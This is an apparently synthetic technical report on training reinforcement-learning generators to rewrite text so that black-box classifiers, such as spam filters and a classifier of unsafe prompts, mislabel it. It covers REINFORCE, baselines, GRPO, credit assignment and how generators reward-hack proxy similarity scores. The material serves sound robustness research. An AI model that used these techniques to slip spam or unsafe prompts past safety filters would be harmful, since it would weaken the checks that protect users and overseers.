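# Reinforcement learning for generating adversarial text, and why its training is unstable

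## Adversarial text, black-box classifiers and the case for reinforcement learning

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Developers usually train a classifier on a large collection of labelled examples. Given a new text, it computes a probability for each category, called a confidence score, and returns the highest-scoring category as the label.

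Classifiers make mistakes, and people can search for inputs that cause a particular one. One method is to train a second model to rewrite texts so that the classifier mislabels them. The model produces a rewrite, a formula converts the classifier's output into a score, and training makes high-scoring rewrites more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. Researchers use the method mainly to find weaknesses that developers can then fix, but spammers could use it too.

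Reinforcement learning has a poor reputation as a way to generate adversarial text. Wong (2017) made the first attempt in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, against a spam filter, and reported that every training run collapsed. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) still warned in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* that this kind of training can be unstable and slow. The instability may come from the method itself or from choices made in particular experiments, depending on how the parts of the training system fit together.

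### What counts as an adversarial example in text

An adversarial example is an input changed so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would still give it the original label. The model under attack is called the target classifier or, in some papers, the victim model. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

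*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on adversarial attacks to work on spam filters in 2004, which showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could defeat a linear classifier and leave the message readable. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. Wide interest came about ten years later, when researchers found that image classifiers using deep neural networks fail on pictures with changes too small for people to see.

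An attacker cannot make invisible changes to text as they can to an image. A digital image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift every number slightly and cap the total shift with a norm, a standard measure of the size of a change. *White-to-Black* (2019) notes that such limits are easy to apply to images because they are points in a continuous space, whereas text is discrete. For example, no word lies one hundredth of the way from "film" to "films". A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), adds that a reader or a spell-checker can notice a changed word, and that the change may alter what the text means, whereas small pixel changes usually don't alter what an image means. As Morris and colleagues observe, two different strings of text are never entirely indistinguishable, so a definition of adversarial text needs some other limit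 on what the attacker may do.

### The acceptability constraints

To attack a classifier F, an attacker starts with a text x that F labels correctly and searches for a text x′ that meets two conditions. First, F must give x′ a wrong label, which can be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one the attacker has chosen (a targeted attack). Second, x′ must satisfy all of the constraints, which are yes-or-no tests C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′).

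Morris and colleagues sort these tests into four categories and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" violates the one on grammar. A version full of stray symbols and digits exceeds a limit on edit distance, the number of character changes between two strings. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered it. Suspicion matters less in some settings, such as document piracy, where downloaders know that the uploader has tampered with the document and do not care.

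The definition requires the true label to stay the same, and similar meaning is a stand-in for that requirement. A rewrite that preserves the meaning usually preserves the label, but not always. If the task is to tell Early Modern from Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. Roth and colleagues therefore test the two separately. Their system rejects a rewrite if a model trained to detect contradictions gives a probability of 0.2 or more that it contradicts the original. It also rejects a rewrite if a second model's numerical representations of the two sentences have a similarity below 0.8, or if a third model rates the rewrite less than 50% likely to be acceptable English. All three tests rely on model estimates, so a generator may learn to pass them with text that a reader would reject.

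People are the better judges, and they have rated published attacks poorly. Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two well-known methods that swap words for synonyms. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the passing mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. When judges had to pick out TextFooler's altered reviews from a mixture with real ones, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a later study, bases its whole evaluation on human judgements. It compares how accurately people classify the altered and original texts, and treats a significant gap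 as evidence that many of the attacks have changed the true label.

Constraints also affect how strong an attack appears. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search procedure, added the grammar checker and raised the similarity thresholds to levels that matched human judgement. The success rate against classifiers for five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. A success rate therefore means little unless its constraints are reported, and rates measured under different constraints are not comparable. The experiment tested only synonym swaps, so it does not show how well classifiers would withstand full paraphrases that preserve meaning and grammar, which a trained generator can in principle produce.

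### How much of the classifier the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the information they require. Some need only the label, some also need the confidence scores, and others need a complete copy of the model, including its parameters (the numbers set during training).

| What the attacker obtains | Common names | Use to someone training a generator |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Hard-label; black-box | Shows whether a rewrite succeeded, but not how near it came |
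| Label and confidence scores | Soft-label; black-box for most authors, grey-box for some | Gives a graded number that improves before the label flips |
| Parameters | White-box | Allows direct calculation of how each change affects the output |

Researchers agree that an attack using only labels is black-box, but disagree about attacks that use confidence scores. The US standards institute NIST defines a black-box attacker as one with minimal or no knowledge of the system beyond the ability to send queries. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes both labels and confidence scores among the possible answers to a query. A survey of security applications, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), mentions only the classification label. Roth and colleagues, whose attack needs confidence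 scores, write that it is grey-box or black-box depending on the definition, and cite Biggio and Roli for the grey-box reading. However, the 2017 text of Biggio and Roli discusses queries that return labels or confidence scores under the black-box heading. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, found that papers also used "grey-box" to mean quite different things. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) recommends that authors simply state what access they allow. This report uses "black-box" for access to either labels or confidence scores, and specifies which of them an experiment used.

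The distinction greatly affects how many queries an attack needs. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that an attack with access to confidence scores needed 13 to 16 queries per text on average, while the label-only attacks they list beside it used 1,000. On one of the three test sets, the label-only attacks still reduced the classifier's accuracy slightly further, to 1.3% compared with 2.0%. The researchers warn that the comparison is not like for like.

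### Searching afresh or training once

Most published attacks on text classifiers run a new search for each input. A typical search first deletes each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the true label falls, to find the words that matter most. It then tries replacements for those words one at a time, querying the classifier after each, and keeps the change that lowers the confidence most. The search stops when the predicted label changes or it reaches its query limit.

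Search works without a training phase, but it must start again for every text, which can take many queries to the classifier. Morris and colleagues ran two search procedures under the same constraints on 1,000 film-review sentences. TextFooler's greedy search succeeded on 91.1% and needed 77 queries per text, while GeneticAttack, which recombines candidate texts, succeeded on 95.0% and needed about 3,226. A search can also produce only the texts that its permitted edits allow, so one that swaps single words will not restructure a sentence or change its style.

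The alternative is to train a generator once and reuse it. The generator takes the original text as input and writes the adversarial version as output, much as a translation model turns one language into another. Roth and colleagues say each new text takes a few milliseconds, compared with minutes or even hours for search. Their generator can also produce many candidates for the same input, and they drew 48. Most of the work shifts to training, which requires its own queries to the classifier and may fail altogether.

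The two approaches can be combined. Chen and colleagues trained a small part of BERT, a widely used language model, to propose replacement words, then ran the usual kind of search over the proposals. The target classifiers judged whether one sentence follows from another. When the same search used BERT without this training, the classifiers were correct on 5.7%, 3.0% and 2.1% of the texts in the three test sets. Training lowered these figures to 2.0%, 0.9% and 0.8%, but the search with ordinary BERT suggestions had already caused most of the drop in accuracy. The query counts exclude queries made during training. The attack also doesn't explicitly check grammar, and in one example the decisive edit replaces the full stop after "people" with the letter g.

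### Why ordinary training fails, and what a reward changes

Neural networks normally learn by gradients. A training program measures the error in the output, then works backwards through every step of the computation to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would alter that error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The calculation requires access to every step, and every step must respond smoothly to small changes.

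A generator that attacks a closed classifier meets neither condition. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and choosing a token is a discrete step with no gradient to follow. The classifier's owner also does not reveal its parameters, so the attacker cannot calculate how the classifier's output depends on the text.

Researchers have found ways around each obstacle separately. Several white-box attacks use the model's gradients to estimate which character or word swap would do the most harm, although *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that white-box methods are difficult to adapt to text because text is discrete. An attacker without the parameters can train a substitute model on the target's outputs and attack that, hoping the same texts will also fool the target. The attacker can then compute gradients on the substitute, but still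 has to work with discrete tokens.

Learning from example pairs doesn't solve the problem either. An attacker could train a generator on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, just as translation models learn from pairs of source and target sentences. Vijayaraghavan and Roy did this as a first stage, using paraphrases and misspellings, but they point out that it doesn't guarantee that the output will defeat the classifier. A sentence has many valid paraphrases, and the training pairs don't show which few the target classifier gets wrong.

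Reinforcement learning asks for less. It treats the generator as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. Each complete text that the policy produces receives a reward, a single number, for example the drop in the classifier's confidence in the true label. Training tries to raise the average reward over all inputs x and all rewrites x′ that the policy π might produce:

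maximise E[r(x, x′)], with x drawn from the data and x′ drawn from π given x.

The reward can come from any source, because the method differentiates only the probability that the policy gave to the text it produced. The attacker can compute this probability exactly because the attacker owns the policy. The basic procedure, REINFORCE, raises the probability of sampled texts in proportion to their reward. This avoids both obstacles, but the attacker now knows only how the sampled texts scored and has to infer from those scores how to change the policy. The texts are also sampled at random, so the result depends partly on chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much the outcome varies.

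### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" has a second use in machine learning, and the overlap has confused the discussion of instability. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two models against each other. The generator produces artificial data, and the discriminator, a classifier, learns to distinguish them from real data. Each improvement in one model changes the task of the other. The aim is realistic output, which does not require fooling an existing classifier.

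Wong noted the two senses in a footnote because her system borrowed from both. She started from a method that adapts GANs to dialogue by passing the discriminator's score to the generator as a reward, and replaced the discriminator with the spam filter. She states that the filter stayed fixed throughout, yet she attributes the generator's collapse to the instability of "GAN-style training". A GAN is distinguished by an opponent that changes during training. Her generator had no such opponent, so a changing opponent cannot explain the collapse. Retraining the classifier does introduce one, but this has its own difficulties.

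A third expression, "adversarial training", usually refers to a defence. Vassilev and colleagues define it as repeatedly generating adversarial examples and adding them, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training data. The classifier changes here too, but the purpose is to make it harder to attack. Wong did neither of these things in 2017 and listed a true GAN discriminator, updated during training, among ideas for future work.

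## How the generator learns from the classifier's answers

Training repeats a short cycle in which the generator produces text, the classifier scores it, and the training program adjusts the generator's parameters. Much depends on how the program turns the score into an adjustment.

### One training round

A round begins with an input x from the attacker's own collection of texts. Vijayaraghavan and Roy kept their collection separate from the classifier's training data, which they assumed an attacker would not have. Roth and colleagues removed every text that the classifier already mislabelled, since these needed no attack. They also removed texts longer than 32 tokens, because their paraphrase model was trained on short sentences.

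The policy then generates a rewrite x′ one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The program draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and continues until the policy produces an end marker. The randomness is necessary because if the policy always wrote its most probable text, training would never reveal how the alternatives score. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Roth and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.85 and 1.15, and note that higher temperatures give more varied rewrites but fewer valid English sentences.

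Next, the program sends x′ to the classifier and reads its confidence in the true label. A formula converts this confidence into the reward r(x, x′). In the default formula of Chen and colleagues, the part of the reward that measures the attack is the drop in confidence. If the classifier gave the true label 0.92 on the original and 0.60 on the rewrite, this part is 0.32. Most formulas also include a term for preserved meaning, which the attacker computes with a separate model, without querying the classifier again.

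Finally, the program updates the policy, usually after a batch of inputs. Wong used batches of 10. Roth et al. and Chen et al. both sampled one rewrite per input for each update. Each sampled rewrite requires at least one query. The classifier doesn't change during training, so the same rewrite of the same input always earns the same reward.

### The REINFORCE gradient

Let θ stand for all the generator's parameters and π(x′|x) for the probability that the policy, with those parameters, rewrites x as x′. For one input, the average reward is

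J(θ) = Σ π(x′|x) r(x, x′),

where Σ means a sum over every text x′ that the policy could write. Training needs the gradient ∇J, which lists how fast J rises as each parameter increases. The reward for a particular text does not depend on θ, because the generator's parameters appear nowhere in the classifier or the reward formula. A change in θ only changes how often the policy writes each text, so

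∇J = Σ r(x, x′) ∇π(x′|x).

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With Wong's vocabulary of 4,628 tokens and texts of 30 tokens, it has about 10¹¹⁰ terms, each requiring a query. Sampling can estimate a sum of this size if each term carries the probability of its text as a weight, but here the weight π has become ∇π. The log-derivative step restores it. By the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives

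∇J = Σ π(x′|x) r(x, x′) ∇log π(x′|x) = E[r(x, x′) ∇log π(x′|x)].

The symbol E stands for the average over texts that the policy writes, and the program can estimate that average by having the policy write some. With a single sample x′, REINFORCE computes

g = r(x, x′) ∇log π(x′|x)

and replaces θ with θ + αg. Here g is the estimated gradient, and α is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. For a batch, the program averages g over the inputs.

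The factor ∇log π(x′|x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make x′ more likely, and the reward determines how far they move. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log π(x′|x) = log π(x′₁|x) + log π(x′₂|x, x′₁) + … + log π(x′_T|x, x′₁, …, x′_(T−1)),

where T is the number of tokens. Ordinary language-model training already computes each of these terms. As Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) explain in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, REINFORCE amounts to treating the model's own samples as correct answers, weighted by their rewards.

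The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples equals the true gradient, only if x′ is sampled from π itself. Changing the temperature, or excluding unlikely tokens as Roth and colleagues do, makes the estimate biased unless the program also computes log π from the altered probabilities.

### A worked example with three rewrites

Suppose the policy can produce only three rewrites of some input and has one logit for each. The rewrites have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The average reward is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.22.

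For a softmax policy, the exact gradient on each logit is the probability of that rewrite multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average:

- first logit: 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.22) = −0.084
- second logit: 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.22) = 0.016
- third logit: 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.22) = 0.068

The ideal update therefore makes the first rewrite less likely and the other two more likely. But REINFORCE computes each update from only the rewrite it sampled. The derivative of that rewrite's log-probability is 1 − p for its own logit and −p for every other logit, where p is the current probability of that logit's rewrite. Multiplying these derivatives by the reward gives the updates in the third column below. The fourth column shows the updates after subtracting a baseline of 0.22 from the reward.

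| Rewrite sampled | Probability | Updates to the three logits, no baseline | Updates with 0.22 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (reward 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.030, −0.020, −0.010 | −0.036, 0.024, 0.012 |
| Second (reward 0.3) | 0.2 | −0.210, 0.240, −0.030 | −0.056, 0.064, −0.008 |
| Third (reward 0.9) | 0.1 | −0.630, −0.180, 0.810 | −0.476, −0.136, 0.612 |
| Weighted average | | −0.084, 0.016, 0.068 | −0.084, 0.016, 0.068 |

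On average, the program samples the first rewrite, which is the worst option, in seven rounds out of ten. Without a baseline, each of those rounds makes that rewrite more likely, because any positive reward raises the probability of the sampled text. The average update still lowers its probability, but only because the rarer samples cause large updates in the opposite direction. Subtracting a baseline of 0.22 makes the worst rewrite's reward negative, so sampling it makes it less likely.

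The baseline also reduces noise, lowering the standard deviation of a single-sample update for the third logit from about 0.25 to 0.18. That is still more than two and a half times the true gradient of 0.068. Averaging n independent samples divides the standard deviation by √n, so the typical error falls to the size of the gradient after about 13 samples without the baseline and 7 with it.

### Which baseline to subtract

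A baseline b changes the update to (r − b) ∇log π. Rennie and colleagues give the standard proof that this leaves the average update unchanged. The extra term averages to b Σ ∇π, which is b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The proof requires that b not depend on the sampled text. If it does, the estimate may be biased, as Roth and colleagues also point out.

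The baseline in the example was the exact average reward. A real attacker doesn't know this average and has to estimate it, using methods that differ in accuracy and in the resources they require.

Wong used a running average as the baseline. Each new value was 99% of the old one plus 1% of the latest reward. This needs no extra queries, but it gives the same baseline for every input. Suppose that rewrites of an easy text score around 0.8, rewrites of a hard text score around 0.1, and the running average is 0.45. The updates then favour every sampled rewrite of the easy text, including the poor ones, and discourage even the best rewrites of the hard text. These effects cancel on average, but they add noise to the updates.

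A separate baseline for each input avoids this problem. In every validation phase, Roth and colleagues generated 48 candidate rewrites of each training text and used their average reward as that text's baseline until the next phase. This baseline is high for texts that the generator can easily turn into adversarial examples and low for the rest. It becomes increasingly outdated as the generator changes between validation phases, and updating it requires another 48 rewrites per text.

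In self-critical sequence training, Rennie and colleagues used the reward of the greedy output as the baseline. The greedy output is the text produced by taking the most probable token at every step. A sampled text becomes more likely only if it scores higher than the greedy one, and the comparison requires generating one extra text per input. In the three-rewrite example, the greedy output is the first rewrite, so the baseline is 0.1. Sampling the first rewrite then produces no update, and the standard deviation for the third logit is about 0.22, between the two earlier figures. Rennie and colleagues developed the method for image captions, and Vijayaraghavan and Roy applied it to adversarial text. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's printed formula wrongly raises the probability of the greedy text when the sampled one scores higher. This is probably a misprint, since their description in words matches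 the original method.

The generator can also sample several rewrites of the same input and compare each one's score with the average of the others. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) tested this against the greedy baseline in image captioning, with five captions per image for both methods. Using the average of the other samples gave consistently lower gradient variance across batches and slightly better captions on all four network designs. Over five repeated runs of one design, the average score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, rose from 127.3 to 127.9. With only one other sample as the baseline, which is a very noisy estimate of the average, the score was 122.1, compared with 122.7 for the greedy baseline in the same setting.

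In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) recommend the same baseline for training language models on human preferences, under the name REINFORCE leave-one-out. They consider it much more effective than a running average because the program recomputes it for each input at each step, but sampling takes more compute.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, also compares rewrites of the same input. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical problems, with 64 sampled answers per question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The average includes the sample's own reward. This is harmless despite the rule about baselines, because with G samples it only multiplies every difference by (G − 1)/G, a reduction of less than 2% when G is 64.

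The division by the standard deviation matters more. A group with rewards of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 produces the same adjusted rewards as a group with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In an attack on a classifier, a trivial difference in confidence can therefore change the policy as much as a large one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that GRPO often uses far more samples per input than earlier methods, because it values each sample only relative to its group.

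Some attackers are trained without a baseline. Chen and colleagues give an update that multiplies the gradient by the raw reward, which combines the drop in confidence with a similarity score. A replacement that keeps the meaning but doesn't affect the classifier still earns a positive reward, so the update makes it more likely. Their trained attacker nevertheless outperformed the untrained one, so a baseline is not always essential.

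### One reward for every token

The reward arrives only after the policy has finished the text, and REINFORCE applies it equally to every token. In the film review quoted earlier, changing "film" to "films" flipped the label. If a generator wrote that sentence, the words "soundtrack" and "cd" would receive as much credit as "films". Working out which tokens led to the reward is called credit assignment.

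*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017), from which Wong took her training method, gives a similar example. A dialogue system answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", and a discriminator gives the reply a low score. REINFORCE then penalises all three words equally. But "I" could also have begun a good answer, such as "I am John", so a fairer method would penalise only the other two words.

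Sharing the reward across tokens doesn't bias the gradient. A word that doesn't affect the reward appears in both good and bad texts, so the credit and blame it receives cancel out over many samples. They still add noise to each update, and longer texts add more because they have more tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes token-level credit assignment as an active research problem for language models.

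Li and colleagues proposed a separate reward for each token, which they called "reward for every generation step". After each token, the policy completes the text five times from that point, and the discriminator's average score for the five completions is the reward for the text so far. If completions of "Skip the" averaged a reward of 0.2 and completions of "Skip the films" averaged 0.7, that would be good evidence that "films" raised the reward. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had used the same idea in *SeqGAN*, a text-generating GAN.

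This method takes a lot of computation. At five completions per token, a 20-token text needs 100 completions, and Li and colleagues had to spread the work over eight graphics processors. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that a more recent method of this kind scales the same way, with the number of extra completions growing in proportion to the number of samples times the length of the text. For an attacker, each completion is also a query to the classifier, so a 30-token rewrite would take 150 queries instead of one. Wong describes only the single-query version, which gives one reward for the whole rewrite.

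Li and colleagues also trained their discriminator to score unfinished texts directly. This was much faster than sampling completions, but it made the discriminator less accurate, and sampling gave better results when there was time for it. An attacker facing a closed classifier cannot retrain it to do this, and the classifier's confidence on half a sentence may be a poor guide to its confidence on the finished one.

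Experiments on other tasks give mixed evidence on whether finer credit is worth the extra computation. Rennie and colleagues tried a baseline that changed with each word and found no significant further gain for image captions. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the program should treat the whole text as a single action, since only whole texts receive a reward. In their tests on human preferences, this preserved performance and sped up learning.

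On mathematical problems, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found the opposite. Their method samples completions from intermediate points in a solution and credits each step with the change in expected reward. To save computation, it calculates one value for each reasoning step and applies it to all the tokens in that step. Each update usually took longer, but training passed the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the total time. They also tested the usual alternative, which takes less computation and uses a second network that learns to predict the reward from an unfinished text. This network ranked possible next steps barely better than chance.

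These differences may come from the tasks. Kazemnejad and colleagues observed that most steps in a solution hardly change the chance of a correct answer, while a few determine it. Adversarial rewrites that depend on one word are similar, so assigning credit more finely might help there too. However, none of the three experiments attacked a classifier, and their rewards did not require queries to someone else's system.

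The reward for adversarial text also usually adds up several goals, such as fooling the classifier and keeping the meaning. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that when every token receives the sum, most of a token's credit comes from goals it did not affect, and that this share grows with the number of goals. The paper compares two methods that calculate the same credit for each goal and differ only in how they distribute it over the tokens. Directing each reward to the relevant tokens gave the better average on all six models and all three tasks, which included writing database queries and following instructions.

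### Writing the whole sentence or filling chosen positions

The amount of guesswork also depends on what the policy can change. The systems of Wong and of Roth and colleagues write the entire output, choosing each token based on the original text and the tokens already written. Such a policy can paraphrase, but it also has to reproduce everything that should stay the same, and it can make a mistake at any token.

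Chen and colleagues use a substitution policy, which leaves most of the text unchanged. During training, the program picks some positions at random, and the policy draws a replacement token for each. The reward then affects only the replaced tokens, so fewer tokens share it. Because the positions are random, the policy learns to find useful replacements anywhere in the text. During an attack, the program instead picks positions using the usual search for influential words.

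This makes the search far smaller. With the 30,522-token vocabulary used by Chen and colleagues, three open positions allow about 3 × 10¹³ combinations, whereas writing 30 tokens freely allows more than 10¹³⁴. The policy is also simpler because it chooses each replacement based only on the original text, but adjacent replacements may therefore clash. The output always has as many tokens as the input, which rules out most real paraphrases.

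Vijayaraghavan and Roy's generator falls between the two. It writes the whole text, but at each word an internal signal indicates whether a change is needed, and a second component can then misspell the word letter by letter. This design lets the generator paraphrase freely while steering its changes towards the words that most affect the classifier's decision.

Counting every possible text exaggerates the difficulty of writing whole sentences. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that a pretrained language model gives almost all the probability to a few tokens at each step, so it rarely samples most of those texts. They argue that earlier reports of REINFORCE failing on language came from models that started from random or weak parameters. But even with only ten plausible tokens at each step, a policy that writes a 30-token sentence has 10³⁰ possible outputs, compared with 1,000 for a policy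 that fills three open positions.

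## What the reward measures and how generators exploit it

REINFORCE works with any reward, so the formula for r(x, x′) determines what the generator learns to write. An adversarial example must fool the classifier while its original label remains correct. The attacker can measure how well a rewrite fools the classifier directly from the classifier's confidence, and the classifier's mistakes are what the attacker is looking for. Judging whether the label is still correct takes a human reader, who can't score every rewrite during training. Attackers therefore use other trained models in place of the reader, but mistakes by these models can reward rewrites for which the original label is no longer correct.

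*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the intended reward R from the proxy R̂, the number the program computes. Training optimizes only R̂. Reward hacking means scoring high on R̂ without doing what the designer wanted it to measure. The paper points out that letting the policy move further from its starting model never lowers the best achievable R̂, because the larger set of policies includes the smaller one. However, R can still fall under the policy that achieves the best R̂.

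### Scoring the attack

The formulas for rewarding the attack itself differ less than they appear to. Wong used the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, "not spam". Vijayaraghavan and Roy used 1 minus its confidence in the true label, which is the same number when there are only two categories. Chen and colleagues used the drop in confidence in the true label from the original text to the rewrite. For a given input, this differs from the other two only by a constant, which, like a baseline, doesn't change the average update.

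Chen and colleagues also tried two variations on the drop. In the earlier example, where confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.60 and the raw drop was 0.32, the variations give these rewards:

- the drop passed through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1: 0.58
- the drop multiplied by the original confidence: 0.92 × 0.32 = 0.29

The sigmoid version gives 0.5 to a rewrite that changes nothing and at most 0.73 to one that succeeds completely. It compresses the differences between rewrites and adds about 0.5 to every reward, which makes training noisier when there is no baseline. Multiplying the drop by the classifier's original confidence ranks rewrites of the same text exactly as the raw drop does, but gives more influence to texts the classifier was sure about.

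None of the three variants was consistently best. The researchers tested each with 11 weights for the attack term and three limits on the number of edits, making 99 configurations. They used a classifier of unsafe prompts to supply the reward and scored the configurations on only 50 prompts, too few to reveal small differences. Accuracy after the attack ranged from 64% to 80%, with no pattern by variant, weight or edit limit. One of the weights was zero, which removes the classifier's answers from the reward. If that setting did not clearly do worse than the others, much of the attack's effect probably came from the search that follows training, or from disturbing the text.

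### Adding a score for meaning

Most systems add a similarity score to the attack score. Wong's reward was

r = λ · (confidence in "not spam") + (1 − λ) · (similarity of x and x′),

with λ set to 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95. To measure similarity she trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a list of numbers and then reconstructs it. She compared the lists for the two texts by their cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. She called this network the "impartial judge", because nobody had trained it to tell spam from legitimate mail. It was not entirely independent, however, since the generator started from the same trained weights.

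Vijayaraghavan and Roy added three terms:

r = 1 · (attack) + 0.5 · (similar meaning) + 0.25 · (similar spelling).

Vijayaraghavan and Roy used trained networks for both similarity scores. They trained the spelling network to approximate edit distance but to count a nickname or abbreviation as close to the full form, because an exact edit distance would treat it as a large change. If both similarity scores run from 0 to 1, together they can add at most 0.75 to the reward. A text that fools the classifier completely but keeps nothing of the original then scores 1, while a perfect copy that doesn't fool it scores 0.75. Vijayaraghavan and Roy warn that very low values for some of the weights can cause semantic divergence, where the rewrite loses the original's meaning. When they set the attack weight near 1 and the others near 0, however, the output drifted only slowly from the original, which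 they credit to the earlier training on paraphrases.

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a paraphrase model to attack sentiment, news and hate-speech classifiers. They objected to similarity scores of the usual kind, which compare numerical representations of two texts. One popular score rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as highly similar, although the sentences report different purchases. They replaced it with mutual implication:

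MI(A, B) = ½ [P(A implies B) + P(B implies A)],

where a model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another supplies both probabilities. The two directions catch different faults. "The film is long and dull" implies "the film is dull", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a rewrite that drops information scores about 0.5 instead of 1. Their reward gave equal weight to the attack and to mutual implication. Before computing it, the program also generated ten candidates and kept the one that a separate tool rated best for fluency and adequacy.

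Chen and colleagues also defined their reward as a weighted sum, with weight α on the attack and 1 − α on a similarity score. In the final system they set α = 1, so the similarity score had no weight. Their generator replaced only three tokens per text during training, and this limit, rather than the reward, preserved the meaning.

### Why no weight fixes a weighted sum

A weighted sum lets a large gain on one term pay for a large loss on the other. In one of Wong's examples, the classifier's confidence that a spam email was legitimate rose from 0.00008 to 0.002 after rewriting. Suppose the rewrite had a similarity of 0.95 to the original. Suppose also that the generator could write a string of words typical of legitimate mail, with a confidence of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.1. With equal weights,

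- the string scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55
- the faithful rewrite scores 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.476

and training favours the string. The faithful rewrite also loses to the original email copied word for word, which scores 0.500. To beat the copy, it needs an attack weight above 0.96, and to beat the string it needs one below 0.46. No weight satisfies both.

The rewrite doesn't fool the classifier either, so this might seem harmless. The table adds a genuine adversarial example with a confidence of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.85, and compares three rewards. The last column uses Roth and colleagues' formula, explained below, and assumes that the genuine example passes all their tests.

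| Text | Attack weight 0.5 | Attack weight 0.8 | Gated reward (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original copied unchanged | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Faithful rewrite, classifier not fooled | 0.476 | 0.192 | 0.07 |
| String of innocent-looking words | 0.550 | 0.820 | 0 |
| Genuine adversarial example | 0.725 | 0.650 | 10 |

With equal weights, the genuine example scores highest, but until a generator finds one, it gets more reward from copying or gibberish than from genuine attempts that fall short. At a weight of 0.8, gibberish scores higher than even the genuine example, and three of Wong's four settings were at least that high. Kassem and Saad list reliance on a single reward number as a limitation of their own system, and recommend methods that treat confusing the classifier and keeping the meaning as separate objectives.

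### Gated rewards

Roth and colleagues multiplied instead of adding. Their reward is

r(x, x′) = max(0, min(10, 35 · δ · V)),

where V is the drop in confidence in the true label. The gate δ is 1 if the rewrite passes every constraint and 0 if it fails any of them. A string of innocent-looking words fails the similarity test, so it earns nothing however thoroughly it fools the classifier. A copy passes every test but earns nothing because V is zero. The faithful rewrite earns 35 × 0.00192 ≈ 0.07, which is tiny but still more than either.

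The reward is capped at 10, which it reaches once confidence has fallen by 10/35, or about 0.29. A drop from 0.95 to 0.66 therefore receives the same reward as a drop to zero, even though with two categories the label hasn't changed. The formula rewards large drops in confidence but doesn't directly reward a wrong label.

The larger problem is that most rewrites may earn no reward. Roth and colleagues ended up with five constraints. If a rewrite had a 70% chance of passing each one independently, only 17% would pass all five, and if half of those lowered the classifier's confidence, about 8% of samples would earn a reward. In a batch of 32, that is two or three texts. If the chance of passing each constraint were 20%, only about one text in 6,000 would earn a reward. A gate is therefore practical only if the starting model already writes acceptable paraphrases fairly often.

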